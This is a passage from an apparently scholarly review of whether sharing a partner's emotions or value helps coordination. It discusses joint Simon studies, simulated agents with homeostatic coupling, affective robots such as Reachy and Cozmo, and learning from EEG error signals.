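Other researchers doubt that these delays have much to do with representing another person's task. A woman sitting alone at one key just presses "the key". If someone sits to her right with another key, hers becomes "the left key", and a shape on the left now matches it. *Exploring social influences on the joint Simon task* describes this spatial explanation and cites evidence that the effect shrinks as the two people sit further apart. Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2014), in *The joint Simon effect*, propose a related explanation, the referential coding account. When someone has two actions in mind at once, she tells them apart by giving more weight to whatever distinguishes them, which in this task is usually left and right.

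Two findings support the doubters. *When co-action eliminates the Simon effect* reports that knowing about a partner's complementary task is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. According to *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality*, the other action has to seem to come from an agent but need not seem intentional. In Atmaca and colleagues' experiments with letters, by contrast, it mattered whether the partner seemed to act intentionally.

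The spatial explanation works less well for the letters, because an S in the middle of the screen is neither left nor right. A partner might still make it harder to concentrate on the middle letter, so that all distracting letters interfere more. Atmaca and colleagues' experiment with an imagined partner makes this explanation less likely, though thinking about a partner could also be distracting.

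A partner's mood also seems to affect the joint Simon effect. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* summarises studies in which the effect was smaller when the partner was in a bad mood, intimidating or competitive, and larger when the partner was in a good mood. It was also larger for romantic partners than for friends. The way a partner comes across may therefore change how much people take that partner's actions into account, so emotion could affect coordination indirectly. But a purely spatial account could also explain these results, if people pay more attention to a pleasant partner and so use that partner more as a reference point.

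Even if the social interpretation is right, these experiments give only limited support to the case against shared value. They show that people represent a partner's task when doing so slows them down, but they don't measure whether it helps them coordinate. The jumping experiment is better evidence that representing a partner's task helps coordination.

### Two agents in a maze

A computer model can show more precisely how much coordination is possible by watching movements alone. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulated two agents that have to press the same button, red or blue. They start at opposite sides of a small maze:

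| | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Open | Open | Start, agent 1 | Open | Open |
| Row 2 | Open | Wall | Open | Wall | Open |
| Row 3 | Open | Red button | Open | Blue button | Open |
| Row 4 | Open | Wall | Open | Wall | Open |
| Row 5 | Open | Open | Start, agent 2 | Open | Open |

Each agent has beliefs about four possible joint goals: both press red, both press blue, or one of the two mixed combinations. In the first simulation, both agents start with a probability of 0.5 for "both red", 0.5 for "both blue" and zero for the mixed combinations.

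The model uses active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will observe and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. An agent gives each plan π a score, its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. In simplified form:

G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

Here o stands for the observations a plan will lead to, and s for the state of the maze, including the joint goal. The first term measures how far the outcomes the agent expects, Q, differ from those it prefers, P, and favours short routes to a win. The second is the average uncertainty, H, of the observations in the states the plan leads to, so it favours routes that give clearer observations.

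On each step of a trial, an agent observes both positions, updates its beliefs about the joint goal, rescores its plans and makes one move. If its partner moves toward red, the agent assigns a higher probability to "both red". After the last move, both agents learn whether they won and update their beliefs again. They carry these beliefs into the next trial, but Maisto and colleagues cap the probability of either goal at 0.7 so that the agents can still revise them.

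On the first trial, going straight to red and going straight to blue score equally well. If both agents take the short route, their first two moves lead to the centre and don't show which colour either will choose. They may then choose different buttons and lose, or one may follow the other and win. In 100 runs of the simulation, success was low at first and nearly perfect once the agents had settled on a colour. When Maisto and colleagues forced one agent to switch colours in an example run, the pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again.

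In a control simulation, the agents could not infer a goal from each other's positions and knew only whether they had won or lost. They kept switching between the colours, and their success fell sharply. This shows that reading movements helped, but Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to wins and losses might also have improved the agents' success.

### A detour that tells the partner something

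In the second simulation, one agent knows that only red will win and the other doesn't. The one that knows, the leader, can reach red in three moves through the centre or in five around the edge. The model estimates how strongly a position points to red by dividing the distance to blue by the sum of the distances to both buttons. If neighbouring squares are one unit apart and the follower has no preference yet, the two routes give it this evidence:

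| Leader's moves so far | Evidence for red, short route | Evidence for red, long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 (at the button) | 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.75 |
| 5 | | 1.00 (at the button) |

A follower that takes the short route reaches the centre after two moves and then has to choose. If the leader has also gone straight, the follower is still 50 per cent sure of red. If the leader has gone round the edge and the follower treats the two positions as separate pieces of evidence, it is about 70 per cent sure of red.

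The leader mostly took the long route in the first five trials, but by about the tenth it favoured the short one because the follower now expected red. In one example run, the pair failed on the first two of 30 trials and succeeded on the rest. When Maisto and colleagues removed the uncertainty term from the score, the leader made fewer detours and the pair improved more slowly. People behaved similarly in an earlier experiment with the same kind of maze. They tended to take the short route only when they had reason to think the follower was already nearly certain.

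Neither agent has a face, and neither learns what is valuable from the other's rewards. The model is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that agents must read each other's feelings to agree on a goal. But the model still includes a form of value, the preferred outcomes P, and Maisto and colleagues gave both agents a preference for pressing the same button. They leave competitive and mixed situations to future work.

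The agents also receive each other's positions and actions directly, whereas a person carrying a table may not be able to see her partner's feet. The leader takes a detour of two extra moves because only its position can inform the follower. If the leader could smile at the red button, it could take the short route from the beginning. Pointing would also work, so this supports adding another signal but not specifically sharing value.

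### What a partner's frustration can tell you

The philosopher John Michael, who later co-authored the 2016 hypothesis, argues in *Shared Emotions and Joint Action* (2011) that minimal accounts of joint action can include emotions without assuming that partners have complex intentions about each other's intentions. He counts an emotion as shared when one person expresses it, in words or otherwise, and another perceives the expression, consciously or not. The emotion helps with coordination if perceiving it makes the two people's actions fit together better.

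*What Are Shared Emotions (for)?* (Michael, 2016) gives the example of a partner who expresses frustration. She may need more support, or the plan may not be working and may need to change. If she is helping someone carry a table, he might notice from her movements alone that she has slowed down, but not that she thinks something is wrong. Her expression shows him how she evaluates the situation, so he can help before she lets go of her end.

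Salmela and Nagatsu (2016), in *Collective Emotions and Joint Action*, discuss four ways in which Michael thinks emotions can help:

- Detecting an emotion gives information, as in the example of frustration.
- Contagion can draw two people's attention to the same features of a situation and bring similar memories to mind, which makes each easier for the other to predict.
- Empathy is a third route.
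- Rapport, or mutual liking, makes people attend more to each other's movements and move more alike, and it gives them a sense of commitment to the task.

These mechanisms require different amounts of sharing. A man can detect his partner's frustration and take more of the weight without feeling frustrated himself, which fits the informational view. Contagion requires him to feel something similar, so it is closer to the shared-system view. Michael's argument gives good reason to expect that signals of value help people coordinate, but much of it would still hold if people had no shared value system.

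Salmela and Nagatsu object that Michael's conditions are too weak, because they don't require the two people to feel the same kind of emotion. On their account, people share an emotion when they have similar feelings, evaluate the situation similarly, and are all aware of this. They argue that emotions coordinate people better when those emotions are about the same thing. Shareholders who catch each other's fear of a crash may each fear only for their own money, and if they all rush to sell, they all lose. Two people carrying a table who are both afraid of damaging it have a common reason to slow down.

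Michael replies that his account is about people's ability to coordinate, while Salmela and Nagatsu's is mainly about why people are motivated to act together and keep cooperating. This distinction helps in judging the experiments, because most of those that measure value are about motivation.

### People like to do things together

If people weighed only their own effort and rewards, they should work with a partner only when this leaves them better off than working alone. *Crazy for you! Understanding Utility in Joint Actions* (Curioni, Voinov and colleagues) tested this by asking adults to choose whether to solve a task alone or with a partner, while varying how demanding coordination was. People preferred to act together even though coordinating reduced their individual utility.

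Acting together may therefore be rewarding in itself, as Salmela and Nagatsu also argue. But people could enjoy a partner's company without learning anything from the partner's successes. Nor does a preference for acting together show that people coordinate better when they do. In this experiment, joint action left them worse off by the usual measure.

Brain imaging gives some evidence that it matters who shares a reward. Smith, Zaff and colleagues (2025), in *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function*, scanned 45 young adults who guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than 5. A correct guess won $10 and a wrong one lost $5, and the participant split the result equally with a close friend, a stranger or a computer. After the scan, 43 of the participants rated how winning and losing had felt, from −5 to +5:

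| Partner | Winning | Losing |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 3.65 | −2.86 |
| Stranger | 0.77 | −1.56 |
| Computer | 0.53 | −1.47 |

The ventral striatum also responded more to wins shared with a friend than to wins shared with a stranger, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). It was also more closely coupled with the temporoparietal junction when the friend shared the win. Participants received $5 from a shared win whoever the partner was, so money alone can't explain the difference. A response to the friend's familiar face is also an unlikely explanation, because the striatum showed no comparable difference for losses.

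The study aimed for 100 participants, but the pandemic cut recruitment short. The difference between friends and strangers was smaller in people who were more sensitive to rewards in general.

Participants rated winning with a stranger only slightly higher than winning with a computer, which may be the most interesting result for joint action. Strangers can still carry a table together, so strong pleasure at a partner's gains can't be a general requirement for coordination. Such pleasure may help more between friends, but this experiment didn't test that, because the partners did nothing except receive money.

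### How little direct evidence there is

To show that emotion improves coordination, an experiment has to change the emotion and measure how well people act together. Bieńkiewicz, Smykovskyi and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the gap between emotion and joint action*, found that researchers had mostly studied emotion and joint action separately. Most models of emotion concern individuals, and models of how people synchronise their movements usually leave out emotion. One exception is a proposed model of orchestras with components for both emotion and timing. Researchers had occasionally manipulated or measured emotional qualities in pairs, but Bieńkiewicz and colleagues knew of no such work on synchronisation in larger groups.

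They argue for combining the two fields, which is reasonable given the many links they describe between moving together and liking each other. But people who move in time often come to like each other, so finding that well-coordinated pairs feel closer doesn't show that the feeling improved their coordination. The review by Vesper, Abramova and colleagues mentions an experiment in which an uncooperative partner changed participants' response times. Here too, it is hard to know whether participants responded to the partner's feelings or behaviour.

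No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied a partner's expressed emotion during a joint task while keeping the partner's movements the same and measuring the pair's performance. So the claim that reading a partner's feelings reduces the need to monitor their movements is still almost untested.

### Holding the movements fixed

Such an experiment could use a virtual table. A participant holds one end and sees her partner's hand and face on a screen. The table has to go through one of two doorways, and one of them is too narrow. Only the partner can see which. His hand movements come from recordings, so they are identical in every condition, and the researchers change only what she sees of his reactions:

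- In one condition, his face falls when the table heads for the narrow doorway and brightens when it heads for the wide one.
- In another, the same expressions appear on randomly chosen trials.
- In the third, his face is covered.
- In the fourth, his face is also covered, but a coloured frame around the screen gives the same information as the matching expressions.

The researchers would count collisions and measure how long she took. If she did no better with the matching face than with the covered one, his expressions would add nothing useful to his movements. If the matching face and the coloured frame helped equally, information about value would be enough. If the face helped more than the frame, the result would be harder to interpret, because people have had a lifetime of practice with faces and only a few minutes with the frame.

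A private bonus could help to distinguish sharing a partner's pleasure from treating it as evidence. The partner would earn extra money whenever the table goes toward the left doorway, even if it doesn't fit, and she would know this. His smile at the left doorway would then be weak evidence that it is wide enough. If she shares his pleasure, she should still tend to speed up toward the doorway, but if she treats his smile as evidence, she should discount it and watch his hands.

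The researchers should also vary how early his hand shows which doorway is right. In Maisto and colleagues' maze, the short route reveals nothing until the last move, so another signal would help most on that route. If expressions reduce the need to monitor movements, they should prevent more collisions when his hand turns late than when it turns early, and she should look at his hand less often.

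A recorded partner can't respond to the participant, which makes the task less of a joint action. Two real people could do it instead, with a computer changing the expression on an animated version of the partner's face. The partner's movements would then differ between conditions, since he would react to whatever the participant did differently, so it would be best to run both the recorded and live versions.

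## Robots and simulated agents with social-affective value

A robot that helps carry a table could also learn from its partner's facial expressions. If the person winced at a narrow doorway, the robot could learn to slow down at the next one, without a programmer having to list every kind of doorway in advance. Lowe and colleagues proposed a humanoid robot with this kind of ability in 2019, but most of what researchers have built since then works differently.

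### The robot proposed in 2019

Lowe and colleagues wanted a robot that could keep learning throughout its life while working with people. In their design, a neural network would learn how good or bad things are, partly from what happens to others. A slower part would use symbols for emotional relations, such as "Anna is afraid of the gate", and the network's learned values would give these symbols their meaning. The robot could then recombine what it had learned to deal with new situations. For example, if it had the information that Anna and Ben were about to carry a table through that gate, it might predict trouble without ever having seen the two of them there.

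The design was mostly a plan. In the 2019 paper's abstract, Lowe and colleagues write that they "are developing" the mechanisms, and they mention no robot trials. The symbolic part was at an even earlier stage. Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues, including Lowe, still cited the 2019 paper as theory in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023).

### A robot that asks for a cookie

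Markelius and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a person learned from a robot's reactions. In their pilot study, six adults saw a simulation on a laptop of Reachy, a humanoid robot with movable arms, head and antennae. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version with 28 participants in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*.

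Reachy has three homeostatic variables, which are internal quantities that an agent tries to keep near a set point. They stand for hunger, thirst and curiosity. In the larger study, each variable has a set point of 0.5 and decays like this:

H = 0.5 · e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of steps since someone last satisfied the need, and τ is 12 for hunger, 10 for thirst and 8 for curiosity. If nobody has satisfied any of the needs for five steps, hunger is at 0.33, thirst at 0.30 and curiosity at 0.27. Curiosity is furthest below its set point, so it determines what Reachy asks for.

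Reachy can ask only by saying "bada", "paba" or "wada". The person then offers a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. If the object satisfies the need, Reachy receives a reward of +1, beeps cheerfully and makes a gesture. Otherwise it receives −1, looks down, lowers its antennae and makes a sad sound.

At the start, none of the three words means anything. Suppose Reachy says "wada" when hunger is its most urgent need, and the person happens to offer the cookie. Reachy becomes more likely to say "wada" the next time it is hungry, and the person has a reason to offer the cookie again. Over many trials, the two can settle on a small shared vocabulary.

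The researchers varied the gesture that followed a correct choice. In the differential outcomes condition, each need had its own gesture. In the pilot study, for example, Reachy moved its arms after a cookie, nodded after a drink and wagged its antennae after the teddy bear. In the control condition, Reachy made one of the three gestures at random.

The pilot results favoured specific gestures, but with three people in each condition this could easily have been chance. In the larger study, every participant did 25 trials in each of four conditions. Heikkinen and colleagues also varied how Reachy chose its words. In two conditions it always used the word that had worked best so far, and in the other two it chose a word at random 10 per cent of the time.

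A mean reward can be converted into the share of correct choices by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Someone who guessed would be right a third of the time. The table shows the last eight trials:

| Gesture after correct help | Reachy's choice of word | Mean reward | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the need | Always the best so far | 0.473 | 73.7% |
| Specific to the need | Sometimes random | 0.304 | 65.2% |
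| Random | Always the best so far | 0.170 | 58.5% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 0.259 | 63.0% |

On average, people made the correct choice 69 per cent of the time with specific gestures and 61 per cent with random ones. The difference was less than one extra correct choice in eight trials, but it was statistically significant (p = .017).

The paper contains two misprints that make it harder to check. One is the F value for this comparison, printed as .488, which could not produce the reported p value of .017. The reported effect size, a partial eta squared of .194, implies an F of about 6.5 with 28 participants, which does give p = .017. The correct value is probably 6.488, with the first digit lost in printing.

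The other misprint is in Reachy's learning rule, where Q is the learned value of saying a particular word when a particular need is most urgent:

Q ← α · Q + r

The paper sets α to 5, supposedly to keep the values from diverging, but this would make them diverge. Three correct choices in a row would take Q from 0 to 1, then 6, then 31. If the first choice were wrong, Q would be −1, and a correct choice would then lower it to −4. With an α of 0.5, the values would stay between −2 and 2, so a decimal point may be missing here too.

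### What the person learned and what Reachy learned

In this experiment, differential outcomes benefited only the person, who learned from Reachy's distinct gestures. Reachy learned only from its own rewards of +1 and −1. It did not observe the person's face or winnings, and its reward did not depend on how the person felt. The experiment therefore did not test vicarious learning by a robot, although it comes from the same group as the 2019 proposal.

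It does support the older theory about individual learners. After a correct choice, the person learns nothing new from a specific gesture, because the cheerful beep has already confirmed that the object was right. According to associative two-process theory, the gesture can still help because the person comes to expect waving arms after "Wada", and this expectation prompts them to offer the cookie.

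However, the random gestures may also have confused participants. Someone who saw Reachy nod after one cookie and wag its antennae after the next might have looked for a meaning that wasn't there. Two people told the researchers they found it hard to tell what was a reward. A third condition with the same gesture after every correct choice would show how much of the difference came from this confusion rather than from the benefit of distinct gestures.

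The mean reward also depends on both partners. It rises when the person remembers the words better and when Reachy uses them more consistently, and each makes the other easier. Heikkinen and colleagues report that performance improved more across the session with specific gestures than with random ones. Part of that difference is due to a lower starting point, since people were right on 40 to 45 per cent of the first eight trials with specific gestures and 48 to 50 per cent with random ones.

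Reachy's occasional random words made no significant difference in the last eight trials. With a 10 per cent chance on each of 24 trials, Reachy would make only two or three random choices, and a third of those would be the word it would have said anyway.

When Heikkinen and colleagues asked participants how the task had felt, the answers included 31 negative remarks and 15 positive ones. The most common complaint was that the task was confusing. Some people pressed the wrong key, and others couldn't tell "bada" from "paba". Everyone also had to forget the old vocabulary three times, because Reachy started afresh in each condition.

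### When the robot gives feedback or receives the prize

In *Differential Outcomes Training of Visuospatial Memory*, Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), also from the Gothenburg group, asked healthy young adults to remember locations on a screen. Participants worked with no robot, a simulated robot or a physical Furhat, which has a customisable face. Differential outcomes improved accuracy in all three setups and at every level of difficulty.

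The robot spoke and changed its expression only at the end of each trial, when it repeated the result on the screen, so participants never needed its face to learn anything. But those with the physical robot reported feeling less stressed and more in control. This could matter for people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, whom the researchers ultimately want to help and who often give up on long training programmes. The study doesn't show whether a robot would keep them training for weeks. In a follow-up, *Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots*, Ravandi, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared different types of feedback from such a robot.

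Abubshait, McDonald and Wiese (2021), in *Examining Social Cognition with Embodied Robots*, tested whether people learn as well when a robot gets the rewards as when they get them themselves. The robot was Cozmo, a small tank-like toy with a screen for a face. Participants repeatedly chose between two coloured squares, one of which won 60 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. They played for a chance at a gift card in half of the blocks and for upgrades for Cozmo, such as new batteries, in the rest. When they played for Cozmo, it sat below the participants' screen and blinked occasionally.

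The researchers recruited 60 people and analysed data from 51. Before this task, one group had played an electronic memory game without Cozmo, another had played with Cozmo for 20 minutes, and a third had taken it home for five days. Those who had just met Cozmo learned most slowly, but this applied to their own prizes as much as to Cozmo's. Abubshait and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty excited or distracted them.

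Only the people who had lived with Cozmo learned at different speeds for the two recipients, and they learned faster for themselves. (The paper's table gives p = .02 for this result, but the text gives .83. The test statistic, −2.18, corresponds to about .03, so the .83 seems to belong to a different comparison.) Closeness between humans seems to have the opposite effect. Abubshait and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's brains responded more weakly to a stranger's winnings than to their own, but not more weakly to a friend's.

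This study doesn't show that the other two groups cared about Cozmo's batteries as much as about their own gift cards. The participants may simply have liked choosing the right square. Unlike the study by Gueguen and colleagues, this one had no blocks in which nobody won, which would have helped test that explanation.

### Making a partner's hunger count

None of these robots is better off when its partner is better off. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man built this dependence into simulated agents, first in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and then in an extended study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They started from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none.

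Each agent has a drive, D, which is larger the further its energy is from its set point. The possessor's reward is the reduction in its drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant, β:

r(t+1) = β · (D(t) − D(t+1))

With homeostatic coupling, the partner's drive becomes part of the possessor's own:

D = D_own + w · D_partner

Yoshida and Man set the weight w to 0.5. They compared four conditions, which differed in whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy and whether its drive included the partner's:

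| Condition | Observes partner's energy | Drive includes partner's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Almost never passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Almost never passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner is low |

In this simulation, energy is either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3.00. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent eats. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food, it takes that 10 per cent risk, which raises its own drive by 0.29 on average. Without coupling, it gains nothing from passing, so it eats. With coupling, feeding the partner reduces the possessor's drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.47, which is much more than the 0.29 it risks.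 When both are low, eating reduces the possessor's drive by twice as much as passing does, so it should feed itself first.

In two harder environments, agents again learned to help only in the conditions with coupling. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other brought it food.

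### Was the helping built in?

For the two simpler environments, this result follows almost directly from the reward. An uncoupled possessor that can see its partner's hunger has no reason to act on it, since nothing the partner does affects the possessor's energy. The simulations confirm that the learning algorithm finds the best policy under each reward, but they don't show that observing someone's need is never enough to produce help.

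In the open field, even an uncoupled agent had a selfish reason to help, because either agent could have an accident at any time and would then depend on the other for food. But accidents were rare, with a chance of 1 in 2,000 per step for each agent, and the learning algorithm discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. If accidents had been more frequent, the agents might have helped each other without any coupling.

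*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites the coupling result as support for the broader claim that care can emerge when an agent's homeostatic self expands to include others. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the programmers built in the agents' concern for others, and the agents learned only how to act on it.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent small enough to inspect in full. The agent plans ahead by predicting its own internal state and choosing the actions that lead to the best one, but it doesn't learn. As before, information about the partner's energy changed nothing until Sanyal fed the partner's distress into the agent's own regulation.

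Sanyal says that this isn't empathy, and that observation might lead to helping in richer systems. He also says that the coupling is more than a relabelled reward for helping, because the agent's score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. This distinction is thin, because one of the four quantities in the score is the agent's "body-budget error", which Sanyal defines as the agent's own distress plus the weighted distress of the partner. The partner's hunger therefore lowers the score directly.

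In Yoshida and Man's coupled agents, a partner's meal works as a vicarious reward, which is one thing Lowe and colleagues' hypothesis requires. But Lowe and colleagues' observer uses vicarious reward to learn how to act for herself by watching her partner, whereas Yoshida and Man's possessor uses it to learn how to act for its partner. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of agent needs to monitor a partner's movements less when the two carry something together.

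### Reading a partner's state from the outside

In most of these simulations, the program gives the agent its partner's true energy, but a robot would have to estimate a person's state from what it can see. Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent a kind of face, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from the agent's energy. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its face. It then applied the same decoder to the partner's face and used the result in its drive.

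This works only because both agents express hunger identically, and Lowe and colleagues make a similar assumption about human partners. The possessor also has an advantage over people because it receives the five numbers that describe its own face at every step.

The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
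|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's face, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Sees the face and has coupling | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

Training the decoder clearly helped agents that also saw the partner's face. With coupling alone, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it helped. Surprisingly, even an untrained decoder, which turns faces into arbitrary numbers, helped. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being continuous here, since it didn't happen when energy was only high or low. The numbers may sometimes have risen and fallen with the partner's hunger by chance, which would also explain why the results varied so much.

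Sanyal deliberately gave the agent a wrong value for its partner's energy, and the agent stopped helping altogether. Its helping therefore depends on the content of the signal, but the test covers only one kind of error. If the estimate made a well-fed partner look hungry, the agent would probably keep giving away food its partner doesn't need.

Another approach does without faces. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent imagine swapping places with someone else and use its own learned values to judge how good that would be. It then chose actions by a weighted average:

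Q_emp = β · (own value) + (1 − β) · (value after swapping places)

In this formula, β is the agent's selfishness, and when β is 1 the agent ignores everyone else. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could harm the other by colliding with it. The robot had learned from experience that collisions were bad for itself. By simulating itself in the cat's position, it learned to avoid harming the cat, even though it had no explicit penalty for harming it. A harmed cat left the room and was no longer a danger, so more selfish robots survived more easily.

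Bussmann and colleagues note that the method fails when the robot and the other agent benefit from different things. A robot that gains from plugging itself into a wall socket would conclude that the cat would like this too. They suggest letting the other agent signal when something bad has happened to it, so the robot can learn where its projections fail. The robot also needed to know what the room looked like from the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight, which no real robot could know. In *EMOTE* (2023), the agent instead infers the other agent's rewards from that agent's behaviour and combines them with its own in a weighted sum.

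### When a rough estimate is good enough

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) studied projection in larger groups in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what it sees happen to the others to estimate how well they are doing. In a game called Clean Up, five agents earn rewards by eating apples, which stop growing if a river fills with waste. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so agents that care only about their own rewards rarely do it.

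Agents that estimated each other's rewards cleaned the river and collected about as many apples as agents that were given the true rewards. The most productive group knew the true rewards and valued the others' success. It collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Another group used estimates and disliked having either more or less than the others. It collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got a fifth of the harvest.

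Among the agents that disliked inequality, those with estimates of the rewards even collected more than those with the true rewards. This may be entirely because only the agents with estimates also looked ahead to what each position was likely to bring. The true rewards show only what each agent has earned so far, so an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far better off than one that has been cleaning, even though new apples are about to grow near the cleaner.

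When agents could see only the part of the map around them, they estimated immediate reward as accurately as before, but the look-ahead led them to misjudge each other's prospects. Cooperation among inequality-averse agents then collapsed. A robot could make a similar mistake with people. It might correctly read relief on its partner's face as they set the table down, but not realize that the partner still has three flights of stairs to climb.

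Mohamed and colleagues also gave two of the five agents a double reward for each apple, which made the others' estimates of their rewards wrong. These errors did little damage, as the poorest agent still did better than in the corresponding groups with true rewards, and the total harvest was similar. But the test was mild, because all the agents still liked apples. The agents that valued apples more did not get a larger share of them in any of the groups. An agent that hated apples, or wanted something the others had never experienced, would be much harder to understand by projection, and Mohamed and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

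Accurate estimates mattered more in a game where agents had to leave some apples uneaten so that more could grow, and agents with the true rewards produced the most. One reason is that agents could fire a beam that took 50 points from its target, while an apple was worth only 1. These large penalties dominated what the reward model learned, so its estimates for eating an apple were poor.

### How much weight to give a partner

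Even a perfect estimate does not determine how much the partner should count. Yoshida and Man used a weight of 0.5 throughout and did not report results for other weights. In their row of squares, the drive is the square of the energy shortfall and a meal reduces the shortfall by 0.1, so a meal lowers the drive of an agent that is short by x by 0.2x − 0.01. Ignoring the energy used on the way, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 does better to give its food away when the partner's shortfall is more than about twice its own. With a weight of 1, it would feed whichever of them was hungrier.

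Sanyal calculated the exact weight at which his agent switches from eating its food to passing it to its partner. In a task with a single decision, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent eats the food if the weight is below about 0.91 and passes it if the weight is higher. Eating leaves the agent with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44.

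That threshold doesn't carry over to other situations. When Sanyal's agent had to fetch the food and carry it down a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for it to help, provided that moving and staying alive used little energy. When these used more energy, the agent didn't help at any weight he tried, up to 1. In the low-energy version, raising the weight above 0.25 mostly left the agent worse off when it helped. An engineer who tuned a robot's concern for people in one setting could find that it helps too much or not at all in another.

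Bussmann and colleagues tried several weightings of the robot's and the human's rewards in a game where the two collect nine batteries. Each player's first battery is worth 1, their second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4, whereas in a split of five and four, the player with five would earn 4.0 and the other 3.4. The batteries were divided most equally when the robot weighted both rewards equally. With a selfishness of only 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human, who moved at random.

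An equal weight isn't always safe when two agents respond to each other. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's face shows only its own hunger. People's faces also show their worry about others. Suppose that two agents each add the other's whole distress to their own, with weight w:

D₁ = d₁ + w · D₂

D₂ = d₂ + w · D₁

The term d is the distress that comes from an agent's own needs. If only the first agent is hungry, with d₁ = 1, its total distress settles at 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 when the weight w is 0.5 and 5.26 when it is 0.9. At a weight of 1, the distress grows without limit. A robot that becomes alarmed when its partner does, and shows that alarm on its face, would need a fairly low weight or some way to recognise when its partner is reacting to the robot's own alarm.

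## Artificial agents that learn from human reactions

Most engineers who want a robot to learn from people record how someone reacts to its actions and use the reaction to change what it does next. They don't give the robot hunger or distress to share. Suppose a robot is helping a woman carry a table, and she winces as they reach a doorway. The robot's program could treat her wince as a negative reward and learn to avoid whatever causes it. It could treat the wince as her judgment of the robot's last movement. Or it could treat it as evidence about her goals, for example that she cares more about the paint on the door frame than about getting through quickly. Only the first case involves something like a vicarious reward. In the other two, the robot learns in the way the informational view describes.

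### Brain signals added to the reward

The most direct way to treat a reaction as a reward is to convert it to a number and add it to the task reward. Researchers have recently tried this with error-related potentials, brief changes in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. The person doesn't have to press a button, speak or make a face to produce this signal.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that the person had just seen an error, and for most people it was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A simulated robot arm then learned to move a can to a goal without hitting the objects around it, and received 1 − *p* as an extra reward. Late in training, it succeeded in 39 per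 cent of test attempts, compared with 54 per cent for an arm with a detailed hand-designed reward and zero for an arm with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same kind of data in a similar task and varied the weight of the brain signal, α:

r_total = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

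| Weight α | Success | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight on the brain signal helped, but a heavy one made the arm perform worse than it did with no brain signal. The arm with the heaviest weight also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that it became too cautious because the heavy weight amplified the decoder's errors. The formula may also encourage caution, since an arm that does nothing alarming receives a small reward at every step, whether or not it moves the can.

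These figures varied widely from run to run. The study concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in its table only a weight of 0.3 did so, and only slightly. In the study with Lee, the largest of three weights (0.7) worked best, although the weights may not be comparable because the two studies turned *p* into a reward differently.

The experiments show that a signal this noisy would be good enough to learn from. But the people in the recordings never saw the simulated arm, so the experiments don't show that people would produce such a signal while watching it for hours, or while carrying one end of a table.

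### Feedback as a comment on an action

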